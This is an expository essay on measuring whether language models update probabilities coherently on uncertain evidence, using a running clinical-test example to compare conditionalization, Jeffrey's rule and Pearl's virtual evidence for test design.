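# Testing Whether Language Models Update Coherently on Uncertain Evidence

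## Credences, uncertain evidence and coherent updates

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude often have to judge how likely something is from only partly reliable information, like a witness statement or a search result. A model updates coherently when it changes its probabilities in response to such information by the amount the rules of probability prescribe. Those rules, and the arguments for following them, come mostly from Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies degrees of belief and how they should change.

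Suppose a doctor asks a model how likely it is that a patient has a particular disease. One in ten patients with the same symptoms has it. A blood test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The doctor hasn't seen the lab's printout, only a colleague's note with the words "probably positive".

The doctor wants to know whether the hypothesis H, that the patient has the disease, is true. The evidence claim E is that the test came out positive. The note is evidence about E, which is in turn evidence about H. If the doctor had the printout, this would be a textbook exercise. Most of the difficulty arises because the note leaves E in doubt.

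### When the result is certain

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. In this example, H is the claim that a patient has a disease, and E is the claim that the patient tests positive. Since 10% of such patients have the disease, a sensible credence in H before hearing about any test is 0.10. The conditional probability P(H|E) is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. Another 90 positives come from the 900 patients without the disease, so P(H|E) = 90/180 = 0.50. Only 10 of the 820 patients who test negative have the disease, so P(H|not E) is about 0.012.

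Bayes' rule reaches the same figure from the test's error rates:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.50

The sum is often easier in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1−p). The odds on the disease before the test (the prior odds) are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a positive result is if the patient is ill with how probable it is if the patient is well: 0.90/0.10 = 9. Then

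posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 9 = 1

which is even odds, or 50%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and on this log-odds scale the same update reads −2.2 + 2.2 = 0. The attraction of log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence simply add. A second positive test, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would contribute another 2.2 and bring the credence to 90%.

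Conditionalization is the move from the old credence in H to P(H|E) on learning E. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into two steps: setting the credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then scaling up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. This only works if E becomes certain, and the colleague's note does not make it certain. As long as the note bears on the disease only through the test result, the doctor's credence in the disease should end up between 1.2% and 50%. Jeffrey's rule, the subject of the next section, determines the exact value. If the note brings the credence in E to 80%, that credence should be about 40%.

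### Coherence and calibration

A set of credences is coherent when it follows the rules of probability. The Stanford entry gives an example of incoherence in which a person has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If these credences set the prices at which the person will bet, they will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person spends $105 to get $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

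Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. They asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, treated the answers as prices, and computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In one especially bad draw, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined, which should have been 0.7833. This error can be detected without knowing the stock's actual return.

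That is coherence at a single time. Coherence across an update also requires the new credences to follow from the old ones by the appropriate rule.

Calibration is agreement with outcomes. A model is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out true. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, state the two requirements for language models as separate norms, and the doctor's clinic shows why they have to be separate:

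- A model that gives every patient a 90% chance of having the disease and a 10% chance of not having it is coherent, and badly calibrated, since only one patient in ten is ill.
- A model that uses the test result when asked whether a patient is ill (50% or 1.2%), but falls back on the general rate when asked whether the patient is well (always 90%), is calibrated on every figure it gives. For a patient with a positive test, its two answers add up to 140%.

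The second model is plausible because users ask related questions in separate sessions, and a model may draw on different information each time.

*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) describes coherence as a constraint "from within" on how beliefs fit together and, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, holds that it isn't enough. Andrews and Sarkar agree that coherence falls well short of accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In their experiment, the models with more coherent forecasts were mostly more accurate too (a rank correlation of 0.91). But looking at accuracy alone would have missed most of the difference in coherence, because the guaranteed profit differed about a hundredfold between the best and worst models, while their Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast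 and outcome) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

### Three ways for evidence to be uncertain

The words "probably positive" could have come about in quite different ways, and the right response depends on which.

One possibility is that the colleague looked at a test strip in poor light and saw what might have been a line. The Stanford entry describes a gambler who glances at a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the racecourse will be muddy. When an observation is unclear like this, there may be no sentence that captures what the observer learned. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell. A listener knows that a recording of Shakespeare features either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and starts at about 50% for each. After hearing the voice, the listener moves to about 90% for Gielgud.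 Something definite in the sound justified the move, but few people could write down what it was, so the new credence is all there is to work with.

The uncertainty may also come from a fallible source. The result itself was clear, but the colleague copied it from a screen and sometimes makes mistakes. A source model can quantify this uncertainty by stating how often the colleague writes "positive" when the test was positive and how often when it was negative. If the colleague is right nine times in ten in both cases, a report of "positive" has a likelihood ratio of 9 for E. The credence in E then rises to 66%, not 90%, because positive results are fairly rare to begin with (18%).

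The hardest case is a source of unknown reliability, as when the note is unsigned and the doctor can't tell whether its author is careful. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies. The reader can assume that the source is moderately reliable, right with probability 0.66 for instance, because people would hardly bother to communicate if they weren't right more often than wrong. Or the reader can judge the source by how plausible its report is. Two formal models, one by Bovens and Hartmann and one by Olsson and Angere, use the second strategy. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* explains that in both models the source's reliability determines how much its report counts, and the report is also evidence about the source, so that a claim that the Earth is flat, for example, mainly lowers the listener's opinion of the speaker.

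The clinic's figures show the effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the unknown author is equally likely to be a careful colleague, who is right nine times in ten, or someone who filled in the form by tossing a coin. After a report of "positive", the credence in E rises from 18% to only 34%, and the credence that the author is careful falls from 50% to 33%, because a positive result was less expected than a negative one. The same note can therefore justify a credence in E of 66% or 34%, depending on what the reader may assume about its author, so a test item that leaves this open has no single correct answer.

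### What "the model's credence" means

A person's credence is usually taken to be a state of mind. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, compare this mentalist reading with a behaviourist one, on which credences are formal constructs that an observer derives from an agent's choices. A behavioural test needs a definition close to the behaviourist one but slightly broader, in which a model's credence in a claim is the probability that it reports or that its outputs imply.

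The tester can get such a number by asking for a percentage, by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of the last method. The credence in a claim is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes when asked whether the claim is true, divided by the total for yes and no together. If the yes-answers have probability 0.6, the no-answers 0.2, and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

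Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the different numbers a model gives reflect a single underlying credence. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test or take a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For the best of them, the plain stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse, and often required a higher probability before acting when the experimenters described the same decision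 as a bet.

So for strong models, at least, a reported probability gives information about more than the model's habits in reporting probabilities. But it also depends on the text that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each stretch of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which stretch came before. A credence in this sense therefore belongs to a model together with the text in front of it. This suits a test of updating, which can compare the same model with and without the note.

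### Whether norms for belief change apply

Hofweber and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They accept that some norms of rationality apply to some language models. Pre-training teaches a model to reproduce text full of contradictions, so there is no reason to expect coherence from it at that stage. Later training can reward truthful answers, and they argue that the usual case for coherence in people then applies to models too. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be.

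But this covers only credences held at one time, and they reach the opposite verdict about change over time. Bayesian updating means conditionalizing on new evidence, and they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. People get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others in communication. Language models have no perception, and training on pictures from comic books wouldn't supply it, because such pictures lack the right connection to the world. Engineers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing it directly, but that is an outside intervention and not a response to reasons. They conclude that norms such as Bayesian updating "do not yet apply" to many present models.

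The argument seems weaker for the doctor's adviser than for the cases they discuss, fine-tuning and editing, which alter the model itself. A note in the prompt doesn't alter the model, and it looks much like learning from others through communication, which Hofweber and colleagues count as evidence when people do it. Kim and colleagues treat text in the prompt as evidence and record how the model's confidence changes. On a set of science questions, the average confidence of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when a supporting passage came with the question. It fell to 0.71 when the passage belonged to a different question, although irrelevant text should have made no difference.

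People also have trouble identifying their evidence. Jeffrey asked, "What is the 'new evidence' on which we are to condition?", and used the Gielgud recording to illustrate how often people can't answer. His approach was to take the old and new credences as given and ask under what conditions the new ones properly follow from the old. A model is, if anything, an easier case, because the tester knows exactly which words went into the prompt.

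The test may concern a model's plan for responding to evidence rather than change over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main arguments for conditionalization support the norm that anyone who has a plan for what to believe on learning E should plan to conditionalize. A model with fixed weights resembles such a plan because the weights already determine how probable each answer is for every note the doctor might paste in.

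A test that makes no claim about inner belief, however, needs none of this. The tester asks for the probability of the disease without the note, then with it, and checks whether the second figure is what the chosen rule gives. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its "true" beliefs. The doctor has reason to want the right number whether or not the model is obliged to produce it.

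If we accept this reply, we can conclude only that a model's answers depart from a standard, not that the model is irrational. We also give up much of what draws researchers to the subject. Keeling and Street point out that researchers typically want insight into a model's processing and, eventually, models that are honest about how confident they are. Reported numbers can't establish either, because a model might produce good ones by imitating a careful person. Hofweber and colleagues concede that their measure captures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to lie.

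If we don't assume that a model has a credence that drives its answers, we also can't expect good updating on test items to carry over to other kinds of decisions without evidence that it does. Smolin and Wilder provide some of that evidence. For the most capable models, a relationship between credence and decision fitted in two of their domains predicted decisions well in the third. But they studied single-shot decisions, and the shifts in credence they tracked within a case came from the model's own reasoning, not from a new report of doubtful reliability.

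## Jeffrey's rule as the standard

In the best-known illustration of Jeffrey's rule, from his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, they have credences of 0.30 that the cloth is green, 0.30 that it is blue and 0.40 that it is violet. Afterwards, these are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The observer can't conditionalize on the colour, because no colour has become certain.

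Suppose the observer also thinks that green or blue cloth has a 40% chance of selling tomorrow and violet cloth an 80% chance. Before the look, the credence in a sale is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the look gives no information about sales except through the colour, the 40% and 80% stay the same and only the colour credences change. The new credence in a sale is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42.

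### Deriving the rule

When there are only two possibilities to weigh, E and not E, the derivation takes two steps. *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, from Jeffrey's online textbook, starts with the law of total probability. All coherent credences obey it, including the new ones:

new P(H) = new P(H|E) × new P(E) + new P(H|not E) × new P(not E)

This is no help yet, because it contains two new conditional probabilities that nobody has worked out. The second step assumes rigidity, which means that the experience has left both of them at their old values. Substituting the old values gives Jeffrey's rule:

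new P(H) = P(H|E) × new P(E) + P(H|not E) × new P(not E)

If E becomes certain, new P(E) is 1 and the last term is 0. This leaves new P(H) = P(H|E), so ordinary conditionalization, or Bayes' rule for updating, is a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

For a worked example, take a clinic where one patient in five has the disease, so P(H) = 0.20. The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. Then

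P(E) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.34

P(H|E) = 0.18/0.34 = 0.529

P(H|not E) = 0.02/0.66 = 0.030

The doctor glimpses the printout from across the room and thinks it probably shows a positive result. If the glimpse moves P(E) from 0.34 to 0.7, then, before rounding the conditional probabilities,

new P(H) = 0.529 × 0.7 + 0.030 × 0.3 = 0.380

The credence in the disease rises linearly with the credence in a positive result, from 0.030 when the result is certainly negative to 0.529 when it is certainly positive. Each increase of 0.1 in the credence in a positive result raises the credence in the disease by about 0.05.

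The four combinations of illness and test result show what the rule does to the rest of the doctor's credences.

| | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.180 | 0.371 |
| Well, positive | 0.160 | 0.329 |
| Ill, negative | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Well, negative | 0.640 | 0.291 |

Both positive rows grow by the same factor (0.70/0.34, or about 2.06), and both negative rows shrink by the same factor (0.30/0.66, or about 0.45). The odds of illness among patients with a positive result therefore stay at 9 to 8. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) points out the same scaling in a horse-racing problem from a 1901 textbook. News raises one horse's chance of winning from 2/11 to 1/2, and the solution multiplies the chance of each of the other two by 11/18.

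### When rigidity holds

Jeffrey proves that rigidity is both necessary and sufficient for the rule. Whether to use it therefore comes down to whether the experience changed P(H|E) or P(H|not E). (Psychologists have also asked whether people keep these fixed in practice.)

Rigidity can fail even when E becomes certain. In an example from Jeffrey's textbook, someone draws a jelly bean from a bag in which half the green ones are lime and half are mint. They see that the bean is green, so their credence in "green" becomes 1. They also see its shade, and they know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so their credence in mint should be 2/3. If they had instead learned the color from a trustworthy telegram that read only "green", the right credence would have been 1/2.

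A language model that reads about the bean in a prompt is like someone who gets the telegram. This makes rigidity easier to arrange in a written test than in one with photographs, although text can carry extra information too. The textbook also describes a pathologist who examines tissue from a tumour and settles on credences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in three diagnoses. The chances of surviving five years under these diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so her credence in survival should be about 0.68. If her report also mentioned that the tumour had spread, those survival chances would no longer apply.

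Rigidity can also fail in a less obvious way. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005) argues that a change in belief can itself give grounds for changing a conditional belief. For example, a doctor who becomes fairly sure that a patient who seems healthy has tested positive may start to doubt the test's published error rates. The paper concludes that updating rules of this kind are tools for judgement and not valid rules of inference.

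We can always make rigidity hold by dividing the possibilities finely enough. In each row of the table above, the patient is either definitely ill or definitely well, and no experience can change that. But the doctor would then need a new credence for every row, and adding up two of them would give P(H) directly. Jeffrey describes this as starting over "from scratch". The rule is useful only when a few new credences determine many others.

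### Arguments for the rule

The derivation shows that the rule is correct if rigidity holds. Philosophers and statisticians have looked for independent reasons to follow it in arguments about betting, accuracy, and changing one's mind as little as possible.

The betting argument for Jeffrey's rule extends the Dutch book to bets made at different times. *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019) summarizes the two main results. Brad Armendt proved in 1980 that anyone who updates in some other way will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss, and Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that anyone who follows the rule is safe from this.

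The clinic shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose that the doctor's P(H|E) is 0.529 before the glimpse and 0.60 after it, for no good reason. A bookmaker who knows that this will happen can proceed as follows:

1. Before the glimpse, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the doctor for $52.90. It pays $100 if the patient is ill, and the bet is off if the test was negative.
2. After the glimpse, the doctor thinks the same ticket is worth $60 and buys it back. The doctor is now $7.10 down if the test was positive, and even if it was negative.
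3. The bookmaker sells the doctor a ticket that pays $7.10 if the test was positive. At the doctor's new credence of 0.7, a fair price is $4.97.

The doctor loses $4.97 whatever the facts are. But the bookmaker can guarantee this loss only by knowing in advance which way P(H|E) will move. If it moved because the doctor happened to notice something informative, like the shade of the jelly bean, nobody could have planned the bets. So the argument shows that it is a mistake to change a conditional probability without a reason, but it can't be used to determine whether an experience supplied one.

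Diaconis and Zabell take the second approach. They hold the new P(E) fixed and look for the complete set of credences closest to the old one. Jeffrey's rule gives a closest set under three common measures of distance between probability distributions, though under one of them, the variation distance, other sets are equally close. They call this approach "mechanical updating" because it doesn't require checking whether rigidity holds.

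Jeffrey didn't think these results made rigidity unnecessary as a premise. He argues that we already knew the rule is right exactly when rigidity holds, so the results show only that the measures of distance are good ones. A later result in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2010) makes his reply look stronger. Jeffrey's rule doesn't give the closest set of probabilities on ordinary Euclidean distance, which Diaconis and Zabell did not consider. The preference for small changes therefore supports the rule only if we have already chosen a suitable measure, and that choice is hard to defend without appealing to rigidity.

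Leitgeb and Pettigrew also argued from accuracy. Under their norm, people should adopt the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated using their old credences, where inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. This leads to ordinary conditionalization when evidence rules out some possibilities, but not to Jeffrey's rule when evidence only fixes a new P(E). In that case, people should add the same amount to their credence in every possibility within E, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies each credence by the same factor.

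In their example, a person in the distance is Paul (credence 1/3), Jeff (1/2) or Taj (1/6). Paul and Jeff are male and Taj is female. A glimpse moves the credence that the person is male from 5/6 to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, while their rule gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected inaccuracy is 0.780 for Jeffrey's rule and 0.778 for theirs, which is a tiny difference. (The paper prints 35/54, or about 0.65, for the second figure, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

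In the clinic example, their rule would put the doctor's credence in the disease at 0.360 instead of 0.380. It would also reduce the "ill, negative" row to zero, making the doctor certain that no patient with a negative result was ill, even though glimpsing a probably positive result gives no reason to believe that.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew don't conclude that Jeffrey's rule is wrong. If rigidity is one of the constraints the new credences must satisfy, only Jeffrey's rule satisfies them all, so their accuracy norm permits no other rule. They also say that their theory doesn't determine whether rigidity should be a constraint.

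So none of the three arguments removes the need for rigidity. This is a bigger problem for a general theory of rational belief than for a test, since a test designer can often write the item so that rigidity holds. The rule then follows from the probability axioms alone, whether or not the arguments from betting, distance or accuracy succeed.

### Where the new credence comes from

Jeffrey's rule takes the new P(E) as given. In the cloth example, it determines how the 0.70 for green affects the credence in a sale, but not whether 0.70 was a sensible response to the candlelight. Someone who jumped to 0.99 would satisfy the rule equally well.

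In 1978, Hartry Field proposed replacing the new credence with a number that measures the strength of the experience itself and would multiply anyone's odds by the same factor. The glimpse in the clinic multiplied the odds on a positive result by about 4.5, from 0.52 to 2.33. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that each repetition of an experience would then count as new evidence. If the doctor glanced at the same printout three times in the same conditions, the credence in a positive result would rise from 0.34 to 0.70, then 0.91, then 0.98, although the second and third glances provided no new information.

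Garber's objection is a good one if the factor is supposed to depend only on the experience. It has less force if we can say how the experiences are related. For example, a second glance at the same printout adds almost no evidence to the first, whereas a second test would provide new evidence.

Jeffrey's rule discards the old P(E), so the new one must already take it into account. Trpin describes three people who watch a die roll in poor light. One was almost certain that all its faces were red, another that all were blue, and the third that half were red and half blue. They have the same visual experience, and all three come away with a credence of 0.5 that the die landed red. If the first two apply Jeffrey's rule, they lose nearly all their confidence about the die because of a look that told them almost nothing. It would be more sensible for them to stay close to their original credences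 in red.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept that constraints such as the new P(E) come from outside their theory. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a tester has to supply those constraints. If a model reads "probably positive" and gives the disease a probability of 0.30, the tester can't tell whether it made a reading error (the wrong credence in E) or a propagation error (the wrong step from E to H) without also knowing the model's credence in E after reading the note.

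### When the order of updates matters

If one glimpse moves P(E) to 0.7 and a later one moves it to 0.4, the doctor ends up at 0.4, but at 0.7 if the order is reversed. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) calls this the "destructive" character of Jeffrey's rule. Ordinary conditionalization avoids this problem because learning two facts with certainty gives the same result in either order.

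The order of updates on two different claims sometimes affects the final credences. Diaconis and Zabell imagine four suspects, a, b, c and d, who are equally likely to have committed a theft. One piece of evidence brings the credence that the thief is left-handed to 0.8, and another brings the credence that the thief is a woman to 0.7. Suspects a and b are left-handed, and a and c are women. The final credences for a, b, c and d are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06 in either order, because handedness and sex are independent among these suspects and updating on one doesn't change the credence in the other. Diaconis and Zabell prove that the order is irrelevant if and only if each update, made first, would leave unchanged the credences that the other one sets.

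The three people in the distance don't meet this condition. Jeff and Taj have black hair and Paul is blond, so hair colour carries information about sex. Suppose that one glimpse sets the credence in "male" to 1/2 and another sets the credence in "black hair" to 3/4. Jeffrey's rule gives Paul a credence of 0.25 if the update on sex comes first and 0.15 if the update on hair comes first.

Some philosophers regard this as a fatal flaw, since the order in which someone has the same experiences shouldn't affect the conclusion. Leitgeb and Pettigrew reply that swapping two new credences isn't the same as swapping two experiences. They trace this standard reply to Field and Skyrms and find it most explicitly in Marc Lange. A glimpse that raises P(E) from 0.34 to 0.7 is evidence for a positive result, while one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 is evidence against, so the two can't be the same experience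 even though both end at 0.7.

This seems right, but it leaves open what stays the same when someone has the same experience at a different point in a sequence. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports a subtle error in Jeffrey's attempt to make successive updates independent of order by using relevance quotients, which are ratios of new to old probability. Jeffrey found the remedy but never discussed it in print. One difficulty with these ratios is that reusing them can push a probability above 1. In the clinic example, the first glimpse roughly doubled the credence in a positive result, from 0.34 to 0.70, and doubling it again would give 1.40. Factors that multiply the odds avoid this problem and give the same result in any order.

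### When later information discredits the evidence

Jonathan Weisberg's objection concerns evidence that is later undermined. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) summarizes his central example, in which a jelly bean looks red and the observer then discovers that the light in the room is red. This discovery should reduce the observer's confidence that the bean is red, but Jeffrey's rule seems to prevent that.

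Suppose a doctor looks at a test strip and raises their credence in a positive result from 0.34 to 0.7. If the doctor then learns that the lamp makes every strip look positive, the credence should return to 0.34. But before looking, the doctor regarded the lamp and the test result as independent, because a faulty lamp is no more likely when the test is positive than when it is negative. If rigidity applies to claims about the lamp as well as claims about the disease, the two remain independent after the look. Learning about the lamp then can't change the credence in a positive result, which stays at 0.7.

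*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* replies that the doctor has used the wrong partition. The look changed a conditional probability, because a faulty lamp is now a reason to think that the result was negative, which it wasn't before. Rigidity therefore fails for the partition into positive and negative, and the update needs a finer one, such as one that also distinguishes a faulty lamp from a good one. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* recommends keeping the simple partition but using it only for particular claims. The doctor could use it to update the credence in the disease, without assuming that it also gives the right answer about the lamp.

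Both replies rescue the rule but make it less simple, because the person updating has to foresee what might later discredit the evidence, or at least know which claims to leave out. Konek thinks this concedes too much. *The Art of Learning* proposes a different updating policy, meant to allow for background beliefs and later undermining, and defends it with an argument based on accuracy.

### Sequences that lead to a false conclusion

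Trpin's own objection is that Jeffrey's rule can make someone nearly certain of a falsehood even when none of the evidence is misleading. He counts evidence as non-misleading if the person becomes more confident in E than in not E only when E is true.

In his example, a microbiologist called Freya knows that her sample contains either strain A or strain B of a bacterium, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. A characteristic is present in 75% of inspected parts of strain A and in every part of strain B. Freya inspects 40 different parts, and after each inspection she is 70% confident that the characteristic is present. By the end, Jeffrey's rule gives her a credence of 0.99 in strain A, although the sample is strain B.

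If the characteristic is present, the probability of strain A is 0.375/0.875 = 0.429. If it is absent, the sample must be strain A. So after the first inspection, her credence in strain A is 0.7 × 0.429 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60. Each further inspection raises it, and it reaches 0.80 after five inspections. Starting with more confidence in the truth, strain B, doesn't help for long, since a credence of 0.99 in strain B falls to 0.53 after two inspections.

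The effect doesn't require confidence to stay at 70%. With five possible strains and a confidence that alternates between 90% and 60%, Freya ends up 99% sure of the wrong strain after 250 inspections. Trpin notes that the individual updates look reasonable, and that the problem typically shows only over a long sequence.

One reply is that Freya's evidence was misleading after all. Before the first inspection, she expected to find the characteristic with probability 0.875. Inspecting the sample lowered this to 0.7, so the inspection counted against the characteristic. Trpin rejects this reply because he doesn't think a person's expectations should determine whether evidence is misleading. In his view, the rule gives too much weight to how certain the observer feels and too little to what is true.

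But his example depends on what the 70% means. If it means that Freya's instrument gives the right reading 70% of the time, whether or not the characteristic is present, then a reading of "present" has probability 0.70 under strain B and 0.60 under strain A (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). After 40 such readings in a row, the odds on strain B are about 476 to 1, so the same number of inspections with the same 70% leads to near-certainty in the truth instead of the falsehood.

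The problem in Trpin's version is that Freya's confidence in the characteristic returns to 70% every time, whatever she believed beforehand. A careful observer who was nearly sure of strain B wouldn't let a vague impression reduce her confidence to 70%. The example therefore illustrates the problem of where the new credence comes from, and doesn't show that the step from E to H is wrong. Trpin moves some way towards this view. He finds it promising to let observers judge whether an experience is significant enough to update on, but warns that too much freedom would leave the rule with little to prescribe.

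### What a test designer must guard against

A test designer's most important problem is where the new P(E) comes from, because it affects every item. The designer can state the new credence in E outright or provide a source model from which to calculate it. A note that is "70% reliable" is different evidence from a note that leaves the reader 70% sure of E. Judea Pearl's virtual evidence, which takes a likelihood ratio as input, suits the first better.

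A source model also gives the designer a way to check rigidity. Let R be the fact that the note says "positive". If the note's wording depends on the test result and on nothing else about the patient, then P(H|E and R) = P(H|E), and the same goes for not E. Ordinary conditionalization on R gives

P(H|R) = P(H|E) × P(E|R) + P(H|not E) × P(not E|R)

This is Jeffrey's rule with P(E|R) as the new credence in E. A model that treats the words in its prompt as certain and reasons about how they got there should therefore reach the same answer as one that applies Jeffrey's rule.

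*Updating Probabilities* (2014) examines when the rule agrees in this way with conditioning in a fuller model that includes the agent's observations. It finds few non-trivial situations where they agree, but one realistic candidate is when all the observations concern the same partition. Notes that report only whether a test was positive or negative can fit that description. A note that says "positive, with a very dark line" may not, if the darkness also indicates how ill the patient is.

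Weisberg's objection matters when a later message discredits an earlier one, for example by revealing that the colleague had mixed up two patients. The designer then needs to calculate the answer from a model that includes the mix-up, because an update on E alone discards the information needed to undo it.

Neither order effects nor Trpin's sequences matter in items with a single report. In items with several reports, an answer key that assigns a new P(E) after each one would have both problems. Multiplying the odds on E by a likelihood ratio for each report avoids them, as long as the sources' errors are independent.

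## Choosing the correct answer for each kind of report

The correct answer depends on how a prompt attaches the figure "70%" to a claim. In the clinic example, one patient in five has the disease and 34% of patients test positive. A model that learns for certain that a patient's test was positive should raise its credence in the disease from 0.20 to 0.529. If the prompt reads "you are now 70% sure that the test was positive", Jeffrey's rule gives 0.380. If it reads "a witness who is right 70% of the time says that the test was positive", the answer is 0.303.

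The witness counts for less because positive results are fairly uncommon. The witness's statement is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as probable if the result was positive as if it was negative. The odds on a positive result therefore rise from 0.52 to 1.20, which is a credence of 0.546, and Jeffrey's rule carries this through to the disease:

new P(H) = 0.529 × 0.546 + 0.030 × 0.454 = 0.303

The gap is wider when E is rarer. In an example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone sees the result in the dark and is "80% certain" that it is positive. The probability of disease is 12% if the 80% is their new credence in a positive result, but only 3% if it is the accuracy of the observation.

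The two readings agree when E starts at 50%, since a witness who is right 70% of the time then leaves the listener 70% sure. An item with that starting point can't show which reading a model adopted. In the clinic example, figures between 34% and 50% are much more revealing, because the two readings move the credence in the disease in opposite directions. An instruction to be 40% sure of a positive result raises it to 0.230, because 40% is above the starting 34%. A report from a witness who is right only 40% of the time lowers it to 0.158.

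### Virtual evidence

The calculation for the witness is an example of virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 1988. It is designed for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. As Peng, Zhang and Pan describe in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (2010), the user adds a node for the report, with an arrow leading to it from E alone, and supplies the ratio of P(report|E) to P(report|not E). The report itself is certain, so the user can then apply ordinary conditionalization to it. Only the ratio affects the result, so a report from a witness who announces 70% of positive results and wrongly announces 30% of negative ones as positive has the same effect as a report from a witness who does so for 7% and 3%.

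Peng and colleagues call this "evidence with uncertainty" and the input to Jeffrey's rule "evidence of uncertainty". Both the names and the ideas are easy to mix up. Their own explanation of the ratio starts with the probability that a claim is "actually due to the occurrence" of the event, which sounds more like a credence in E than an error rate.

Chan and Darwiche (2003) analysed Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence together in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*. In a later passage that *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* quotes, they attributed the difference between the methods to how the user specifies the evidence. For Jeffrey's rule, the user gives the credence that results from the evidence, which depends partly on prior beliefs, while for virtual evidence the user gives only the strength of the evidence.

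You can convert one into the other by dividing the new credences by the old ones, which here gives a ratio of 0.70/0.34 to 0.30/0.66, or about 4.5 to 1. In the clinic, becoming 70% sure of a positive result is like hearing from a witness who is right 82% of the time. If 60% of tests were positive, it would be like hearing from one who is right 61% of the time. Peng and colleagues show that the conversion gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule for a single piece of evidence. But it doesn't help a tester who doesn't know which kind of number the prompt contains.

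Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, found the same ambiguity in physics. If someone times a falling ball and writes down 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds, this could mean that the true time is probably within 0.05 seconds of 0.5, which calls for Jeffrey's rule. It could also mean that the stopwatch showed 0.5 and that its readings scatter around the true time, which calls for virtual evidence. They propose following the report's literal wording, using Jeffrey's rule if it states how probable each value is and virtual evidence if it states how well each value explains the evidence. They offer this as a convention, which is good enough for a test because the designer writes the reports.

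Their sample sentence for virtual evidence would still make a risky test item. It describes one value as "twice as likely to explain the evidence" as the other, and a reader could easily take that to mean the first value is now twice as likely to be true. In the clinic example, the intended reading gives the disease a probability of 0.284 and the mistaken one gives 0.363. The wording "This evidence is twice as likely to appear after a positive result as after a negative one" is clumsier but less likely to be misread.

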